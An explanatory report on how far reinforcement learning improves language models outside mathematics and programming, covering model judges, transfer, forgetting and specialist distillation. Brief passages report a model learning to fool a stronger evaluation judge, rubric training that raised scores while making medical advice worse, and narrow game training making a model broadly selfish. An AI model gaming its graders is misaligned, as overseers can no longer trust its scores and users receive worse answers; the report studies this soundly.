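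Language models other than the reward model judged the benchmark responses, but they too were estimating which response is better, so they may favor some of the same features, such as a particular style. On other tests, the trained model barely changed. Its score went from 70.6 to 70.0 percent on a general knowledge test and from 24.8 to 22.1 on an instruction-following test. These judges rated the model's responses higher after RL, but the model did not become noticeably more knowledgeable.

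机器之心's *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026) describes SpyRL, a method that turns creative writing into a game with a checkable answer. Several copies of a model write a story or summary from the same material, but one copy gets a version with parts removed. The copies then read all the results and vote on which one had the incomplete version. The software knows the answer, so it can reward correct votes by rule. A copy that the others suspect gets a lower reward, which encourages complete and coherent writing. This may also encourage the copy with missing material to invent something plausible, which would be a serious fault in a summary.

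Of these methods, SpyRL has the best evidence from human raters. Ten doctoral students compared 400 pieces of creative writing without knowing which model had produced them, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 80 percent of the time on one benchmark and 85 percent on another. The trained model's summaries also overlapped more with reference summaries, a measure that doesn't rely on a judge. On a set of government reports, Qwen3-4B's overlap score rose from 30.2 to 36.7.

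### When one model judges another

Testing with a different model is better than reusing the training judge, but the two may still make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent judges. In another study, a model trained against one judge learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard.

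Judges can also reach opposite conclusions. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers from before and after rubric training, one judge preferred the answers from before training in 1 percent of cases, and another preferred them in 90 percent. Whether training seemed to have succeeded or failed therefore depended on the judge. On writing, the two judges agreed almost perfectly that training had helped.

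Model judges are still useful where researchers have compared them with human graders. The three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their standard agreed with human graders of medical and science responses about as well as human graders agree with one another. But the comparison was on individual criteria, and a response can meet many of these and still be bad advice.

RL can therefore improve some skills outside mathematics and programming. The evidence is strongest for following explicit instructions and for answering questions with a known reference answer, because those gains were confirmed with fixed rules. For creative writing, the evidence is one blind test with human readers. For general conversation and scientific explanation, it comes mostly from language models judging other language models. In medicine, RL raised the rubric score but made the advice worse by the clinicians'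 criteria, though a language model, not a clinician, decided whether each response met those criteria.

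## Effects outside the trained task

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on one task can improve or damage skills that the grader doesn't measure. A developer who tests only the trained task will miss these changes.

### What mathematics training does to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One copy went through RL with GRPO, using only the final answers. Another went through SFT on solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers had removed the wrong ones. Six of their twelve tests show the pattern:

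| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The two copies became about equally good at competition mathematics, but the SFT copy got much worse at common sense and at following instructions. The RL copy improved on all twelve tests. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT copy filled its reply with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical argument.

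Some of the RL copy's improvement on other tasks probably did not come from mathematical skill. Both methods raised the planning score from 11 percent to more than 65 percent, which suggests that the untrained model often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models using an index that divides a model's average relative gain in other fields by its average relative gain in mathematics. RL models usually scored higher than SFT models. But the index can mislead when a model barely improves at mathematics, because the formula then divides by a small number. This is the main reason a second SFT copy, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of 742 for other reasoning tasks while the RL copy had 80, even though the RL copy did better on three of the four tests.

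In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) retested 18 open models that other teams had trained with RL, along with their starting models, on 16 benchmarks. On average, pass@1 rose by 2.9 points in the fields the training had covered and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Three models that each lost more than 20 points outside their field account for the entire average loss, and the other 15 gained about 1.3 points on average. Eight of the 18 also scored lower than their starting models in the field they had trained on, so published gains do not always appear when another team tests the model.

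In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics score rose by 3.1 points, but its average in other fields fell by 1.8. Its programming score improved, while its average on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking fell. They conclude that the gains from reinforcement learning do not carry over to arbitrary fields, but the same training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average in other fields by 1.4 points.

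The two studies started with different kinds of models, which may explain much of their disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained, so any training that taught it to finish and format its answers could raise many scores at once. Hu and colleagues used models that could already follow basic instructions. Mathematics training helped with programming in both studies, and it improved performance on a planning puzzle in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. These results fit the idea that skills transfer between tasks that need similar reasoning. Evidence that mathematics training helps with law or medicine is much weaker.

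### Why RL forgets less than imitation

Researchers call the loss of old skills during new training catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For each task they made dozens of RL and SFT runs with different settings, then compared runs that had learned the new task equally well. RL left the model's scores on six benchmarks of its earlier skills almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most severely after mathematics training.

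Of the measurements tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the trained model's, measured only on the new task. It accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small artificial experiment and 71 percent in the language models. A developer can therefore estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. The size of the change in the weights was a poor predictor.

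In the artificial experiment, a small network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

Suppose the network sees a 4 and initially answers "4" with a probability of 60 percent, other even digits with 20 percent and odd digits with 20 percent. RL rewards all the even answers. The closest fully correct solution drops the odd answers and keeps the others in proportion, which gives "4" a probability of 75 percent. If p is the old distribution and q the new one, the distance between them is

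KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q · log(q / p) = log(1 / 0.8) = 0.22

SFT might instead use "0" as the label for every even digit. If the network originally gave "0" a probability of 5 percent, the distance is log(1 / 0.05), or 3.0. Both networks would classify the picture correctly, but the second would have changed far more. In the experiment, this kind of change damaged the network's ability to recognise clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with pass/fail rewards ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it.

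RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it trains the model on its own attempts. When the researchers trained a model to imitate only its own correct answers, it forgot about as little as with GRPO. A method that learned from good and bad answers written by others caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the artificial experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than RL. So a developer could get most of the benefit without RL by choosing training examples that resemble what the model already writes.

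Shenfeld and colleagues used small models and note that nobody has shown whether the relationship holds in the largest ones. RL can also cause severe forgetting when the training tasks are narrow enough. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a model on single problems one after another. Training on the first problem again raised successes on it from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16, but reduced successes on a related group of problems from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. In a milder case, DeepSeek-R1's score for general answers fell during its first round of RL as its mathematics improved.

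### Changes in behaviour

Narrow training can also change how a model treats others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own winnings in repeated games against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect.

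The model then behaved more selfishly in tests it had not trained on. These included the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money, and a questionnaire about narcissism. A developer who used RL to improve a model's bargaining could cause the same change without noticing, because the grader would count only the money won.

The effect can also be beneficial. OpenAI found that RL that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the improvement lasted when testers tried to undo it. Both results suggest that RL on a limited set of tasks can strengthen a general disposition, though neither concerns a gain in capability.

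### Training specialists and combining them

Side effects are a serious problem for a company that sells one model for many purposes. If it trains the model on one field after another, later training may undo earlier gains. If it trains on all fields together, it has to balance very different tasks and graders in a single run. In 2026 several developers instead trained a specialist model for each field and then distilled the specialists into one model.

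Lambert traces the practice to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights from the Chinese company Xiaomi. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages:

1. SFT on millions of examples produces a general model.
2. Separate RL runs produce specialists in fields such as searching, coding, using tools, mathematics and safety.
3. The general model becomes a student. It writes its own attempts at tasks from every field, and the specialist for each field scores them token by token.

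The third stage is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. In place of one advantage for the whole attempt, each token gets

A = log( P_teacher(token) / P_student(token) ) + α · A_outcome

A_outcome is the ordinary advantage from a grader, and α is its weight. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the first term is log 3, or +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the first term is −1.4. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, while staying close to its own way of writing, as in RL. By Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning, this should limit forgetting.

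Xiaomi published the student's scores before and after this stage, together with those of the best available teacher:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 (RL) | 80.3 |
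| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 (the student itself) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |

On ten of the twelve tests in the full set, the finished student scored above the best teacher or within a point of it. On the other two, it lost 3.9 points in creative writing and recovered only a third of the teacher's lead on BrowseComp. The company's statement that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is therefore too strong. On five tests, including science and creative writing, no specialist had beaten the general model, so RL had improved the skills it targeted and few others.

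Other developers soon did something similar. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained each specialist with SFT and then GRPO, and that distillation "entirely replaced" the company's earlier stage of RL on a mixture of tasks. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten specialists as teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding a specialist doesn't increase the compute needed for scoring. According to Lambert, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models were trained in a similar way.

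A student model distilled from RL-trained teachers can nearly match them on familiar tests and still score below the original model on others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used RL to turn copies of Qwen3-8B into specialists on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy. The students reached 97 percent of their teachers' scores on two easier benchmarks. On three sets of competition problems, the students scored an average of 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B, and the specialists scored 11.4 points below it.

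The second result looks worse than it is because the researchers sorted the benchmarks by outcome. They classed a benchmark as outside the training range if any of the three specialists scored no more than 97 percent of the untrained model's result, so the "outside" group was certain to include losses. A fairer comparison uses a student with a stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B. The student nearly equalled the teacher on the easier benchmarks and fell about 3 points below the untrained model on the harder ones. Distillation did less damage than RL in these experiments. When the researchers combined several sets of problems, distillation lowered the score on the harder benchmarks by 11.2 points, while RL on the same mixture lowered it by 15.7.

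Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that need two trained skills at once. A student model that learned from one teacher for programming and another for long documents improved at both, but on programming problems with very long inputs it scored about the same as the untrained model and below both teachers. This agrees with the experiments on composition, in which models had to practise whole tasks to become good at them. In *Janus-MOPD* (2026), students with teachers from several fields scored lower on three years of AIME questions than students with only a mathematics teacher.

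The popularity of specialist models suggests that narrow RL works well in its own field and that its gains don't spread or combine by themselves. This is only indirect evidence, since companies also have practical reasons to use specialists. Separate training runs are easier to manage, and a new specialist can be added without rebuilding everything else. But each one needs its own tasks, graders and training run, so the human work grows with the number of fields.

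### Why famous results can't isolate RL

Deployed models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easiest. OpenAI's o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME questions. Hu and colleagues report that by late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had solved every question on the 2025 test. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

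This is the pattern we would expect if the case for RL is right. A proof checker is an excellent grader, and the result is far beyond anything in the pass@k experiments. But we cannot tell from a finished proof which part of the model's training made it possible. At least three other things were improving at the same time as RL, and Alpöge also guided the approach.

First, base models improved. DeepSeek tested the base models of its V3.2 and V4-Pro under identical conditions, before either had gone through its main RL training. From V3.2 to V4-Pro, scores rose from 28.3 to 55.2 percent on a test of factual questions, from 62.8 to 76.8 on a programming test, and from 60.5 to 64.5 on a mathematics test, but fell from 63.9 to 59.2 on another programming test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that text prediction by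 OpenAI's base models has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025.

Second, part of the difference between the V4-Pro and V3.2 base models comes from size, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V3.2 has 671 billion. But V4-Flash, with only 284 billion weights, also beat V3.2's base model on most tests, which DeepSeek attributes to better data, design and training.

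Third, developers gave models more help after training. MiMo-V2-Flash's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.4 to 58.3 when Xiaomi changed how the software managed the model's growing record of its search. This 13-point gain required no further training and was larger than any gain from the specialists in Xiaomi's published table.

The way AI companies use compute gives some reason to think that RL mattered a great deal. In SemiAnalysis figures that Lambert reproduces, post-training, including RL, rises from 5 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 percent at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67 to 7 percent. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and using more compute on post-training does not prove that it produced results.

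### Tasks that a model can repeat

Models have been slow to learn some tasks that are easy to check. Dwarkesh Patel's example is computer use, which means operating websites and programs through their ordinary screens. A developer can easily check whether an order went through or a tax form was submitted. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel in identical simulations.

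GRPO requires the attempts it compares to have the same starting point. In programming, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Even if it didn't, the first agent might buy the last item in stock, and the second would then fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. Developers can build imitations of Amazon, Slack or Gmail, but Patel describes this as slow and labour-intensive.

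Computer use differs from programming in other ways too, so it is not a clean test of the argument. Patel notes that pretraining data contains much less high-quality visual material, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Either could explain slow progress even if the simulations were perfect.

Xiaomi's training offers a slightly better comparison. Its programming agents practised on about 120,000 tasks in copied software projects, where a program could reset everything and run unit tests. Its search agents had 150,000 tasks on the real web. The RL specialist in software repair beat the general model by 6.4 points, while the best teacher for BrowseComp was trained with SFT. That fits Patel's argument, but search is an imperfect example. Reading a web page usually leaves it unchanged, so many agents can make the same search, and the weaker result for RL may have another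 cause.

Patel expected computer use to improve greatly once AI could write accurate copies of applications, and thought the problem "may soon be solved". A pipeline by Szot and colleagues already writes simulated apps automatically, but agents use them by calling functions instead of clicking on a screen. If models become good at computer use once accurate copies are easy to produce, that will support Patel's explanation and show that automation can remove the obstacle.

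Developers cannot make such a copy for many other jobs. Patel's examples include building a company, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take years, and nobody can run the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Current RL methods need too many attempts for such work, even if everyone agrees on what counts as success.

### Whether more environments will be enough

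According to Patel, developers are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach models general habits, such as recovering from mistakes and working towards a goal for weeks. They don't plan to simulate every job. Dario Amodei had described Anthropic's approach in similar terms that February. Toby Ord, by contrast, expects performance on tasks without a checkable answer to level off lower.

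An experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on this disagreement. It compared copies of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. It also tested General-Reasoner, which another team had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
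|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, automatic check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 85.4% | 65.0% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable tasks greatly improved conversation, but the score levelled off at about 65 percent, and using 46 times as many questions did not raise it further. With a reward model trained on human preferences, the score reached 79 percent. These results support Ord's expectation when the reward comes only from an automatic check, but they do not show that RL itself has a lower ceiling outside checkable tasks. The scores come from a language model acting as judge, which may rate the same kinds of answers highly as the reward model does. The gap between the two scores remained after a correction for length and formatting.

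The first two columns show that training on conversation improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did, so most of these gains cannot have come from learning mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that badly formatted answers explain little of the change on MATH-500, but other researchers have found that Qwen3 models have memorized questions from that test. Mathematics training did slightly better on AIME, reaching 14.3 percent compared with 11.7 percent for conversation training.

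Xiaomi's results are more encouraging for the strategy of training in many environments. As its programming agent was trained in more of them, the agent's scores also rose on mathematics, general reasoning and other kinds of agent work. These tasks all have checkable answers, so the result is little evidence of whether the gains would extend to work in law or politics.

Patel doubts that practice on office tasks will teach a model to build a company. One reason is Amodei's explanation for why models get worse with very long inputs, which is that developers may train them on shorter ones. Patel argues that if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over fully to long ones, practice on office tasks is unlikely to carry over that far. Patel admits that this may read too much into one remark, and calls how far RL generalises an open, empirical question.

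Patel's other reason is the objection already put to Amodei, that companies still pay to build in skills one at a time. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) quotes Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, who wrote that benchmark progress reflects "billions of dollars" paid to experts for questions and worked examples. Patel acknowledges the counterargument that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately.

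A conversation in the same essay illustrates the disagreement. A biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel didn't dispute this, but objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a job contains hundreds of such tasks, which change from day to day. Even if training succeeded at every task, it could still cost too much to replace a person who learns them without a special training programme.

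Researchers who train models discussed the same question in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked what technical obstacle would most likely explain AI not having transformed the world by 2036. Millidge suggested that models might become extremely good at everything people put into an environment or a benchmark and still do badly in the real world, but thought this unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation in practice. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said it would depend on how far the current combination of transformers and RL is from the best possible way of learning.

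John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge and said that uneven skills limit a model's usefulness. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but work then stalls wherever its judgement is weak or it can't check itself well. Schulman said a model may write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times more productive.
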